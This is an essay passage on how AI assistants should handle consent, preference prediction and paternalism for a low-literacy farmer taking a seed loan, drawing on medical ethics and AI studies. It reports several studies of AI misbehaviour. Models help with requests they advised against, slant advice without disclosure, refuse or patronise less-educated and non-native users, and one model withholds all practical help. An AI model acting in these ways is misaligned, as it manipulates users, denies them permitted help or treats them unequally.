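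In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that if the patient's data contain a statement relevant to the decision, her family should read it with its date and context, because a model trained on it can no longer distinguish a joke from a considered view. If the data contain no such statement, the model fills the gap from general patterns and still sounds like the patient. Marchegiani would use AI to find relevant statements for and against and show them word for word, leaving relatives and doctors to weigh them.

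The dilemma is slightly oversimplified. Many small facts can together indicate a preference that no single statement expresses, and a model might combine them better than a tired relative would. But Marchegiani is right that nobody can tell from a fluent answer how much of it came from the patient. For the farmer's brother, a recording of her saying "never again" about an earlier lender would be more useful than a synthetic voice guessing on her behalf.

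The evidence on whether language models can predict individuals is mixed:

- *Survey answers.* *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites agents built from interviews and surveys that reproduced people's survey answers at 86 percent of the rate at which people repeated their own. This is often quoted as plain accuracy, which it isn't. If someone repeats 80 percent of her answers, the agent would get about 69 percent right.
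- *Digital twins.* *Who are you?* (2026) reports that models given more than 500 answers per person produced responses that correlated only weakly with that person's own (0.20, where 1 is perfect). They did only modestly better than a model with no personal information.
- *Cancer treatment.* Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 examples of a patient's choices between two treatments and had it predict others. It was right 70.5 percent of the time with 28 examples, but only 53 percent with five, barely better than a coin toss.
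- *Kidney offers.* In a May 2026 conference abstract, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same team reports 75.5 percent accuracy from one earlier choice and 80 percent from five.

Both of Cheng and colleagues' tests used synthetic patients generated from real people's answers, and simulated patients probably choose more consistently than real ones. The kidney result also suggests that the model relied mostly on what people have in common, since one earlier choice can't reveal much about anyone. GPT-4 is far behind current models, which might do better on the same tests.

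Language models can also mispredict people's choices by taking them at their word. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), people played a game with AI agents and could talk with them before choosing whether to cooperate. Eight language models then predicted the choices. Reading the conversation made the models more accurate when people kept their word and less accurate when they broke it, so overall it hardly helped. People also cooperated more with an agreeable agent than with an extraverted one, but the models' predictions barely reflected this difference. A predictor that takes the farmer's words at face value could miss that she says yes to a friendly voice and regrets it later.

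### Training a proxy

Sim and colleagues ran four workshops in which 15 people trained and tried out a personal AI proxy, ACPAgent, that would decide about CPR for them. It was built on GPT-4o. Each participant entered what mattered to them in daily life, their goals for care, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to having weeks to live. For each, they made their own choice, saw the system's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed.

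Participants agreed with the system's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 percent. The website of *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a research project at the National University of Singapore's medical school, cites this as an early result for a personalised predictor. But in nine of the 65 cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite. The recommendation matched participants' initial choices in only 56 cases, or 74.7 percent. Giving the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of those initial choices.

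ACPAgent predicted people only slightly better than the crowd did, and with 15 participants, a difference of three cases is too small to show which was more accurate. The nine changes of mind may be the more important result. The reasons may have helped people see what they really wanted, and one woman said the system gave her words for what she was feeling. Or a fluent argument may simply have persuaded them. We can't tell from the study which happened, and Sim and colleagues acknowledge that calling the system personalised may have raised people's trust in it. Two participants complained that it was too agreeable.

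If the assistant recommends the seed loan and the farmer then agrees, her agreement is poor evidence that the assistant predicted her preference. A product team should record her own choice first, as the workshops did, and then compare the assistant's recommendation with it.

### What surrogates want from a predictor

Surrogates are mostly open to help with their decisions. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), Howard, Rivlin and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one would support using a tool that predicts patients' preferences if it made surrogates more accurate. One called it a "roadmap" that would not make the decision for her. The participants were responding to a hypothetical tool, since no working predictor was available to try, and clinicians had selected which people to approach.

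Part of the attraction is relief for the relatives who have to decide. Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of relatives who made decisions in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82 percent of those who made end-of-life decisions. Much of the strain seems to come from not knowing what the patient wanted.

The other five surrogates would not use a predictor, however accurate, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. More generally, surrogates thought that they should determine how to decide, while patients tend to want their own preferences to settle the decision. Predicting those preferences more accurately can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much they should count.

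Some interviewees also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. A participant in the Singapore workshops said that whether to trust such a system depends on who owns it and what they stand to gain. The farmer has the same reason to worry about a phone company that predicts she would like its partner's loan.

### Unequal mistakes

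The fear of bias has some basis, because a model trained on hospital records could learn to treat race as a sign of what someone wants. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, takes the example of do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell staff not to attempt CPR. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have these orders. But forcing a model to recommend them equally often for every group could also be wrong, because part of the difference may reflect real preferences and part may reflect mistrust or poor communication, and the records don't distinguish between these causes.

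Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If a system wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse CPR, she may die against her wishes, whereas doctors and family can usually reconsider a wrong decision to treat. Ahmad therefore proposes penalising the first kind of mistake more heavily. To apply this to a loan, suppose wrongly accepting is *c* times as bad as wrongly refusing, and the probability that the farmer truly wants the loan is *p*. Accepting does less expected harm only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong acceptance is four times as bad, *p* must be above 80 percent. A predictor that is right about 70 percent of the time would seldom justify that much confidence.

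Ahmad also warns of a "frozen self", in which a system keeps applying values that the person has since dropped. Human surrogates make the same mistake. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Similarly, a farmer who borrowed eagerly when her children were small may feel differently about borrowing after one bad season.

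In some communities there may be no single preference to predict. Ahmad notes that families in Confucian traditions often decide together, and that Islamic ethics values consultation. The farmer might think a loan is a matter for the whole household. Even an accurate prediction of what she alone would choose would then be the wrong basis for the decision. According to Ahmad, no hospital had used an AI surrogate as of late 2025, so these objections concern designs rather than documented harm.

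### Supporting the person instead of replacing her

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a 2006 treaty, gives people with disabilities legal capacity on an equal basis with others, including the power to make contracts. It also mentions equal access to bank loans. States must provide whatever support people need to use their legal capacity, an approach called supported decision-making. A supporter may gather information, explain it, help the person think through the options and communicate her choice to others, but unlike a surrogate, the supporter does not choose for her.

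In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the treaty went further and told governments to replace surrogate decision-making with support. If real efforts fail to establish what someone wants, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests. Several governments disagree. Australia and Canada, for example, declared that they read Article 12 as allowing substitute decisions in some circumstances.

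The usual objection is that nobody can help a person in a coma decide, so "best interpretation" in her case looks a lot like substituted judgment. That seems right, but such cases are rare, and most people whose guardians decide for them can express some preference. A more troubling objection is that a supporter can steer someone who depends on him while everyone records the decision as hers. With a surrogate, it is at least clear who decided. Article 12 therefore requires safeguards against undue influence and conflicts of interest, with regular review by an independent body.

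Irish law is meant to combine the approaches. Under a 2015 act, a person can appoint an assistant who helps her understand and express a decision, or a co-decision-maker who makes it jointly with her. A court can appoint a representative to decide for her if neither would be enough.

Article 12 was written for people with disabilities, and illiteracy is not a disability, but its approach suits the farmer better than surrogacy does. She lacks a readable contract and a shared language, and a supporter can provide both. The article's safeguards suit her case too, because an assistant whose owner earns a commission from the lender has the kind of conflict of interest they are meant to prevent. Even without a commission, an assistant could influence her unduly, since Pradhan and colleagues found that language models can slant advice towards their own position without disclosing it.

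### When the user can be asked

Earp and colleagues explain why no one can fully check a prediction about an incapacitated patient. She may have left no record, she can't confirm the answer, and if she dies or recovers as a changed person, nobody will learn what she would have said before. None of this applies to the farmer. She is on the phone and can speak for herself, so she doesn't have the problem that surrogates are meant to solve.

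Asking her also lets her agree or refuse. Even if the assistant correctly predicts that she would agree to the loan, she still hasn't agreed to it. A neighbour who would happily lend you his bicycle has reason to be annoyed if you take it without asking, because he had a right to be asked and might need it himself that day.

A serious counterargument is that people often can't say what they need. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) presents a system that infers users' motives from what they do on their computers. Raters found its insights much deeper than those of an earlier method (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3), though slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). In a trial, the system observed 12 people for at least four days, and actions based on its insights served their underlying needs better. An assistant that noticed the farmer always puts off paying bills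 until her son's money arrives would have learnt something useful about the first debit.

But the assistant should use what it noticed to ask a better question. It could ask, "Your son usually sends money at the end of the month. Would it come before the lender takes its first payment?" This takes a few seconds, and she can correct the assistant if her son has lost his job. Earp and colleagues mention a similar suggestion for medicine, in which a predictor drafts an advance directive while the patient can still edit it. A wrong prediction does little harm when used this way, provided she actually checks it.

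The assistant can ask the farmer what she wants, but her answer may rest on a misunderstanding. In a hospital, the surrogate asks what the patient would choose if she had capacity. The farmer has capacity, so the assistant should work out what she would choose if she understood the loan. Data about past approvals can't answer that, because a system trained on them will have learned from people who tapped "yes" to terms they hadn't understood. The assistant can find out more directly by explaining the loan and seeing what she says. If she understands it and still wants it, whether the assistant may refuse for her own good is a question about paternalism, which predicting her wishes can't settle.

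If she is competent, she can also let someone else decide, for example by telling her brother or a farm adviser, "You pick the lender." This delegated authority ends when she says so, unlike a court-appointed guardian's. She should know roughly what she is handing over, and the assistant should not treat her sounding unsure as permission to decide for her.

If the assistant can't reach her before a loan offer expires at noon, it can usually let the offer go and look for another, or ask the lender for more time. Doctors in an emergency department turn to whoever is available because waiting may be fatal, but a loan offer is rarely that urgent, even before the rains. If her brother answers the phone instead, the assistant could ask him what she would want to know about the loan, without telling him her private business, and pass his answer on to her that evening.

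## Warning, delaying or refusing for the user's own good

The farmer may understand the loan and still want it, even if she expects her account to be empty when the debits start. The assistant can send the application, try to talk her out of it, or refuse to help. Paternalism is interfering with someone's choice for her own good, and philosophers distinguish two kinds. Soft paternalism is interfering only because the choice may be uninformed or involuntary. Hard paternalism is interfering with an informed and voluntary choice because the person would be better off without it.

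### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. Mill thinks this hardly infringes his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

But Mill adds that if crossing the bridge is merely risky, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies the risk. Other people may warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly. The seed loan is also merely risky, since an early harvest or her son's wages might see the farmer through.

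The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). He argued that the state may stop someone from harming himself only if his conduct is substantially involuntary, or if a brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is. A man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs in the belief that it is salt has not chosen to poison himself. Feinberg also requires a choice to be more fully voluntary when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse.

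Feinberg was writing about criminal law, which forces people to obey, whereas an assistant that declines to send a loan application only withholds its help. But the difference is small for someone who can't apply by herself because she can't read the lender's app.

On both accounts, ignorance justifies stopping someone only long enough to tell her what she doesn't know. Once the farmer knows it, that justification is gone, even if she chooses badly.

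### When the warning does not get through

In his bridge example, Mill assumes the man will understand the words "the bridge is rotten". If the man speaks another language, the passer-by can reasonably hold his arm while pointing at the broken planks, or shout for someone who can translate. It is harder to say what the passer-by should do if the man still doesn't understand.

One answer is that the rescuer may hold the man back until he understands the danger. In the loan case, this would let the assistant permanently block anyone facing something opaque, since hardly anyone can understand an unpublished credit score. Another answer is that the rescuer must let go after a reasonable attempt to explain, but then the man may walk onto the bridge still believing it is sound.

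I think whether the assistant should warn, delay or refuse depends on what the person has failed to understand. Dougherty argues that people can accept a risk without understanding its mechanism. The farmer will never know how the lender calculates her score, but she can understand "I cannot find out how this lender decides, and it may charge you more than your neighbour." If she goes ahead after hearing that, she is knowingly taking the risk, and the assistant has no reason to delay her application because of the score.

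A false belief about what will happen to her is different. If she still thinks, after several explanations, that the first debit comes after harvest, she hasn't accepted the risk of an early debit, because she doesn't believe there is one. Sending the application would therefore not carry out her decision. The assistant may keep holding the application, but only while it is trying to correct the misunderstanding, because holding it without trying amounts to refusing.

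The length of the pause should also depend on how much she loses by waiting. Let *q* be the probability that further explanation would change her answer, *L* the loss she would then avoid, and *D* the loss from waiting. A pause is worthwhile while *qL* is greater than *D*. For example, a one-in-five chance of saving her 50 days' income justifies a pause that loses her less than ten days' income. At first, she loses only a few minutes by waiting, but as the rains approach, she could lose the season. Once she has understood the loan and decided, *q* is close to zero, so further delay is not worthwhile.

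### Stopping someone who understands

Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). Conly argues that people predictably choose bad means to their own ends because they underestimate risks and give too much weight to the present, and that information often fails to correct this. For example, a borrower could answer every comprehension question correctly and still count on the harvest coming earlier than it ever has. If a ban would save people from large losses, judged by their own goals, Conly sees little reason to let them go ahead.

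Gerald Dworkin offered a different defence in the essay *Paternalism* (1972), arguing that rational people who know their own weaknesses might agree in advance to limits on their choices, as a kind of insurance. This works well if the farmer has actually said, "Don't let me borrow in the planting month," because the assistant would then be following her standing rule. The defence is weaker if the company merely supposes that she would have agreed.

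Both arguments concern laws, which legislatures can debate and voters can overturn. An assistant's refusal would come from a company that may earn more from one loan than another, and the farmer would have no one to appeal to. The assistant also has less information about her life than she does. It can calculate the debits, but she may not have told it that her brother always lends her money in a bad month, or what her family will eat if she plants nothing. A mistake in its reasoning would also affect every farmer who uses it.

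Refusing also treats her as less than an equal. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), Seana Shiffrin describes paternalism as putting one's own judgement in place of another person's on a matter that is legitimately hers to control. Shiffrin points out that a court can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract without being paternalistic, if it refuses because it does not want to help one person exploit another. The phone company could similarly refuse to connect any customer to lenders who harass borrowers' relatives. That would be a judgement about the lenders and would not imply that the farmer can't run her own affairs.

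These replies seem strong enough to rule out hard paternalism by an assistant deciding case by case. If society wants to ban a type of loan, legislators can do it openly.

### What two developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should weigh a user's wishes against her interests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It asks Claude to respect the user's right to make decisions within her own life and purview, and also to care about her long-term wellbeing. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then do it the programmer's way.

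Askell and colleagues see failing to help as a real downside of caution, and they describe paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. They also worry about teaching a model a rule such as always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might learn to care more about protecting itself than about them.

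They accept reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The farmer would probably endorse relying on an assistant to read several screens of terms, much as she might rely on a literate nephew. She might feel differently if she learned that the company that owns the assistant earned a commission from the lender. The company therefore can't assume she would endorse relying on it until she knows that.

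OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) compares the assistant to a conscientious employee. The assistant may politely push back if a request seems to go against the user's best interests, but it should respect her final decision. OpenAI's examples show roughly where this deference ends. When a user asks whether to leave a partner, the recommended answer is that only the user can decide. When a user who has not slept for two nights wants to fly to Iceland the next day in search of universal truths, the assistant should suggest rest and a conversation with a professional or a loved one, and not search for flights. The second response is soft paternalism of the kind Mill allowed for people too agitated to reflect.

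The farmer is in neither position. She is thinking clearly, but she may have a false belief about the debits. OpenAI asks the assistant, before a sensitive or irreversible action, to state what it will send, who will receive it and whether the recipient seems trustworthy, so that the user can give informed consent. This leaves open what the assistant should do if she doesn't understand the explanation. Anthropic's bug example has the same limitation, because a programmer can understand the objection before rejecting it. For harder cases, Askell and colleagues ask the model to balance autonomy and wellbeing, and admit it is difficult to decide how much latitude users should have.

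Warnings can also come too early. In another of OpenAI's examples, an assistant watching a video call sees someone walk away from a pan on a lit stove, and it should say nothing until black smoke appears. Waiting may suit cooking, where smoke gives the user time to act. With the loan, the first sign of trouble is the first debit, which comes after she has signed, so the assistant has to warn her before then.

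The phone company's instructions can also limit the advice the farmer gets. OpenAI tells its assistant not to steer users towards OpenAI's own paid plans unless this clearly fits their goals and circumstances. But a business may tell the assistant to promote the business's products and not to mention competitors unless asked. An assistant that pushes back for the farmer's sake could therefore be under instructions not to bring up better loans from competitors.

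OpenAI lists revisions to its document in December 2025, mainly about teenagers, and in August 2026, when it added guidance on false premises and on being clear about the assistant's limits. Neither list includes a change to the rule on pushing back, although both include minor edits. Both revisions came before the October 2026 version, which Mowshowitz found broadly similar. Askell and colleagues call their document a perpetual work in progress, so the January 2026 text may also change.

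### How often people hand over too much

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about when people need protecting, based on 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They say a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or actions taken by her or on her behalf don't fit her values.

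A small model first removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest, on a four-point scale from none to severe. It also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as expressions of regret. The researchers read summaries of grouped conversations to avoid reading users' own words.

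Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent, or about 720 conversations in this sample, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent, or about 270. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

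About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Conversations with more vulnerable users were more likely to have the potential to disempower them, and that potential was more likely to be realised. This is a correlation. Vulnerability here means distress or impaired judgement, so it doesn't include everyone who reads poorly.

The rates of actual harm are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice don't always return to say so. The ratings are also fairly coarse. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-point scale, an error of one level can mean calling a moderate case severe. The data come from a chat product, so they don't show how often agents that spend money do harm.

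Users' approval was a poor guide to whether a conversation was good for them. In separate data from people who submitted feedback, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues note that this could reflect a lasting wish to defer, and they don't treat deference as harmful in itself. But a phone company that trained its assistant on ratings might teach it to drop the warnings that borrowers dislike.

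Their definition also gives a reason not to overprotect users. The farmer's belief is inaccurate if she signs thinking the debits start after harvest. But if the assistant ranks safety above planting and so blocks a loan she understands, it replaces her values with its own. Sharma and colleagues warn that this can disempower people even when the AI system means well.

### Warning someone and then helping anyway

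Respecting a final decision can look a lot like giving in. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) tested three models on invented users in distress. Each user described a terrible day, then said that people treated her as past her prime at thirty. Finally, she asked for something she thought would stop people looking down on her: a luxury item, a famous partner, or weight loss through drugs and perhaps surgery. Lee ran each conversation 100 times per model, for a total of 900 sessions, and two raters scored the final replies.

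| Model | Said it would not solve the problem (average) | Helped with luxury item | Helped with famous partner | Helped with weight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

All three models usually told the user that the thing she wanted wouldn't fix how she felt. GPT and Grok then mostly helped her get it, while Claude never did. GPT's responses about the luxury item also varied, even though the prompt was identical every time. It both discouraged and helped her in 60 sessions, only discouraged her in 26, and only helped her in 14.

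Lee calls it adaptive capitulation when an assistant agrees that the world is unfair to the user and then treats this as a reason to help with something it has advised against. An assistant might do this with the farmer by agreeing that banks ignore small farmers, mentioning that the loan is risky, and then sending the form.

I don't think warning someone and then helping is always a failure. If an adult hears that a handbag won't make people respect her and still wants one, helping her choose it respects her decision. Lee's scoring doesn't separate that from giving in, because it counts the help either way. Lee also criticizes Claude's approach, since withholding all practical information treats the user's goal as entirely illegitimate.

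The study's 900 sessions repeat only three scripts, so they are much less informative than sessions with 900 different users would be. The users were also distressed rather than uninformed, which makes them closer to Mill's agitated man than to the farmer. Lee proposes that models add one small cue that invites the user to see her problem differently without contesting her goal, but has not yet tested whether this works. For the farmer, the cue might be a question such as "What would you do if the rains came late?"

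### Mistaking an accent for incompetence

An assistant that looks for users who need protection may pick them out by how they speak or write. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on factual questions, preceded by short invented biographies that varied the user's education, command of English and country. The models tended to be less accurate for users with less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11 percent of questions from less-educated, non-native English speakers, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography. About 44 percent of its refusals to less-educated users were patronising or mocking in tone.

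Newer models have long since replaced all three, so these rates describe only older models. But other studies have found related problems without telling the model anything about the user's background. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared texts in African American English with texts in standard American English. Language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, added typing errors, extra spaces and uncertain or colourful language to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. The models became more likely to tell patients to manage their condition at home.

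None of these studies tested a loan assistant or the models of late 2026, so they can't show whether a current assistant would treat the farmer this way. But they do show that an assistant might refuse her more often than it would a teacher with the same income, explain less to her, or suggest a simpler product.

In spoken conversation, the assistant may also mishear the user. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) found that five commercial systems got an average of 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Recognition has improved much since then, but systems still tend to have less training data for small languages and rural dialects. If the farmer says "before harvest" and the system hears "after harvest", the assistant will think she has misunderstood. It should repeat back what it heard before counting an answer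 as wrong.

OpenAI tells its assistant to apply the same standards to everyone in similar situations. For example, a proof deserves the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. For consent, the best way to do this is to decide when to check comprehension by how large and reversible the risk is. A schoolteacher who applies for this loan should get the same questions as the farmer, because educated trial participants often misunderstood too. The assistant should explain again if someone gets an answer wrong, but not because of a spelling mistake or a rural accent.

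A company can test for unequal treatment by giving the assistant matched pairs of conversations with the same facts and equally good answers, one in standard language and the other in dialect or with poor spelling. It can then compare how often the assistant warned, delayed, referred and refused in each version. It should also compare how much the assistant told each user, since the assistant could send both applications but explain the debits properly to only one person.

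### Responses from least to most intrusive

The assistant has several options between silence and refusal. It should use the least intrusive one that deals with the problem. For the seed loan they are, roughly in order:

1. Inform. Before she answers, the assistant tells her that the lender will take its first payment when she has nothing to sell. This needs no justification beyond the duty to disclose.
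2. Ask again. If she says yes at once, it can ask, "Where will that first payment come from?" It should raise the same objection only once more, because repeated questions become a way of wearing her down.
3. Delay. If her answer shows that she has the date wrong, it holds the application while it explains. It tells her that it is doing so, why, and when it will come back to her. It should never pretend that the app is slow.
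4. Offer a smaller, reversible step. It could ask the lender for a price without sending her contacts, or save the form unsent until the evening. Borrowing for one bag of seed instead of three would limit her loss, but she couldn't reverse it.
5. Refer her to a person. If she still has the date wrong, it can offer to call a farm adviser or relative of her choice, and should say exactly what they need to explain. "Consult a financial professional" is useless in a village that doesn't have one. OpenAI similarly marks it as a violation to answer a question about buying a stock with nothing more than a statement that the assistant isn't a licensed adviser.
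6. Decline. It refuses to send this application and tells her plainly that it has refused, and why. It should also tell her how she could apply without it, and keep looking for other loans.

The order is only approximate, since a call to an adviser she likes may bother her less than a two-day wait. The assistant can also skip steps when time is short. If the lender's page is about to submit the form automatically, the assistant should stop the submission first and explain afterwards, as Mill's passer-by would.

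If she still believes after the first five steps that the debits start after harvest, the assistant should decline to send the application, because the loan she thinks she is agreeing to is not the one in the application. This is soft paternalism, and the refusal should end as soon as she understands when the debits start or finds a loan whose debits do start after harvest.

Suppose instead that she says, "I know it takes the money before harvest. My brother will cover the first month, and if I don't plant, we don't eat." She understands the danger and has a reason for accepting it. The assistant may say once that it would choose differently, and should then respect her decision about the debt, even if it thinks her brother is unreliable.

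Uploading her contact list would put part of the risk on her cousin and everyone else in her phone, and she can't accept it for them. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to consider the wellbeing of people other than those it is working for. If the assistant refuses to upload the whole list, it is protecting third parties, so the objections to paternalism don't apply. It should tell her why it is refusing and ask whether the lender will accept two people who have agreed to be called. If the lender insists on the full list, the assistant can leave that application unsent and look for another lender, without claiming that she is unable to judge the loan.

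## Safeguards that do not depend on understanding

An assistant that refuses to upload the farmer's contact list protects her cousin whether or not the farmer understands the loan. Clinical research relies heavily on protections like this. An ethics committee can reject a dangerous trial before anyone has to decide whether to join it, and a participant who misunderstood the consent form should still get treatment if the trial injures her.

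### Seven requirements, one of them consent

Emanuel, Wendler and Grady (2000), in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?*, argue that informed consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical research. They draw seven requirements from the main codes of research ethics. They do not discuss loans, so the right-hand column is an extension of their list:

| Requirement | In a clinical trial | For an assistant that arranges loans |
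|---|---|---|
| Value | The results could improve health or knowledge | The service meets a real need, such as seed before the rains |
| Scientific validity | The methods can answer the question | The company has evidence that the assistant describes loans correctly |
| Fair selection of participants | Researchers don't choose people for risky studies because they are easy to recruit | The company doesn't send poor readers the loans that other customers turn down |
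| Favourable balance of risks and benefits | Risks are as low as possible, and the benefits justify them | The terms are likely to leave borrowers better off |
| Independent review | Outsiders can approve, change or stop the study | Outsiders can keep a lender off the service |
| Informed consent | The participant understands and agrees | The farmer understands and agrees |
| Respect for participants | They can leave, and researchers protect their privacy and watch over their welfare | She can cancel, and the company tells her about new risks |

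One of their cases shows why consent is not sufficient. Researchers tested a new class of anti-nausea drugs by giving some cancer patients a placebo, although older drugs already worked fairly well. Doctors needed to know whether the new drugs were better than the old ones, so a comparison with a placebo had little value. The trial would have failed the first requirement even if every patient had fully understood the consent form.

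Emanuel and colleagues also do not count payment as a benefit that can justify a risk, because otherwise researchers could make any trial acceptable by paying participants more. Likewise, free airtime for new borrowers should not count in a loan's favour.

Consent protects people's interests and autonomy, but other procedures can sometimes do this, so consent is not always necessary. Under strict rules, doctors may run emergency research on unconscious patients without their consent when experts disagree about which treatment is better. This exception doesn't apply to the phone company, because the farmer is awake and can answer.

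### Review before and during a trial

Researchers want to protect participants, but they also want to finish quickly, win funding and advance their careers. Emanuel and colleagues think these interests can distort even a well-meaning person's judgement, so they want people unconnected with a study to review it. The company that runs the farmer's assistant has a similar conflict if it earns a commission. No general law requires it to put a new loan service before an ethics committee before offering it.

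Many trials also have a monitoring board, an independent group that examines results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. The board can detect harm that no single participant could. Similarly, someone with ten thousand applications can tell whether women pay more under the lender's unpublished score, which the farmer can't tell from one application.

A monitoring board for loans would need to decide in advance when to intervene. Suppose the company expects 5 percent of first debits to fail. If failures were independent, ten or more in the first 100 loans would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time. After the tenth failure, the board could suspend new loans and investigate. Ten failures wouldn't prove that the assistant had explained the loan badly, since a drought could hit many borrowers at once, but they would still be a good reason to stop sending people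 to this lender.

India's experience suggests that review also needs enforcement. Paramasivan and colleagues describe how reports of trials without proper consent led India's Supreme Court to briefly halt approvals of new trials in 2013. New rules then required ethics committees to register and researchers to record audio and video of consent discussions.

### Ceilings on risk

When a person cannot consent, her surrogate may not enrol her in just any study. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the best-known code for medical research, allows her to take part only if the study is likely to benefit her personally or involves no more than minimal risk and burden. The guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) are slightly more flexible:

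- If a procedure could benefit her, researchers must minimise the risks, and the likely benefit must outweigh them.
- If it offers her no benefit, the risk must be minimal, and researchers should normally have studied the procedure first in people who can consent.
- If such a study has compelling social value, an ethics committee may permit a minor increase above minimal risk.

Under the CIOMS guidelines, researchers must normally respect her objection even if her surrogate has agreed.

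A risk is minimal if it is no greater than the risks of daily life or a routine medical examination. CIOMS specifies the daily life of an average healthy person, because otherwise researchers could expose poor people to more danger on the grounds that their lives are already dangerous. A lender could make the same mistake by reasoning that a risky loan is acceptable because the farmer already depends on uncertain rain every year.

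These ceilings protect people who lack the capacity to consent, which the farmer has. But CIOMS also lets committees waive consent for capable adults if a study has important social value, would not be feasible without the waiver and poses no more than minimal risk. The assistant could follow a similar rule and act without her informed agreement only when she could lose very little, such as when looking up seed prices but not when sending her payment records to a lender.

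Small risks also add up, so CIOMS has committees judge a study's total risk as well as the risk of each procedure. Similarly, if the assistant may spend up to $5 at a time without asking, thirty purchases could cost the farmer $150, so she also needs a limit for the season.

### Permission from the community

In some places, researchers need permission from a chief, a council of elders or a school before they can approach anyone. CIOMS advises respecting such customs but never treating this permission as a substitute for the individual's consent, and the Declaration of Helsinki takes the same position. The leader doesn't bear the risks of the trial and may gain from hosting it. If all the leaders are men, they may also overlook what women want. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Medical and health research in low- and middle-income countries* does not accept respect for local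 culture as a reason to disregard women's consent.

Community engagement still helps because a community can see problems that individuals miss and can bargain over them. A farmers' association would probably know which lenders phone relatives. It could refuse to recommend a lender until repayments began after harvest, which would help every member, including those who never understood the original terms. But the association's approval must not count as the farmer's consent. CIOMS warns that engagement can itself pressure people to take part, so the assistant should not tell her that all her neighbours have signed.

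### Equivalents for an AI agent

Several of these protections have counterparts that would work even if the farmer had misunderstood the loan:

| Safeguard | What it would do for the farmer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Cap the total she can owe as well as each payment | Payment limits are common in products; a cap on debts an agent may take on is mostly a proposal |
| Data limit | Keep her contacts out of the application | Law in some countries and a rule in at least one large app store |
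| Reversible default | Save the form unsent, or get a price before sharing data | Guidance for some models; not a general legal duty |
| Cooling-off period | Let her cancel after signing | Law for most consumer credit in the EU |
| Independent testing | Have outsiders try the assistant with farmers before launch | Mostly a proposal for consumer agents |
| Log | Record what the assistant told her, sent and signed | Exists in many products, often with gaps |
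| Redress | Repay her if the assistant causes a loss | Available under ordinary law, usually after a claim; automatic payment is a proposal |
| Human contact | Give her someone who can stop the application | Law for some automated decisions; otherwise up to the company |

Data limits already cover part of the farmer's case. Kenya's 2022 rules for digital lenders forbid them to use a borrower's contact list to chase late payments. Google's app store has barred personal-loan apps from reading users' contacts since 2023. An assistant could accidentally bypass the app store's rule, because it has its own access to the farmer's contacts and could type them into the lender's form. The limit therefore has to cover both what the lender's app can read and what the assistant sends.

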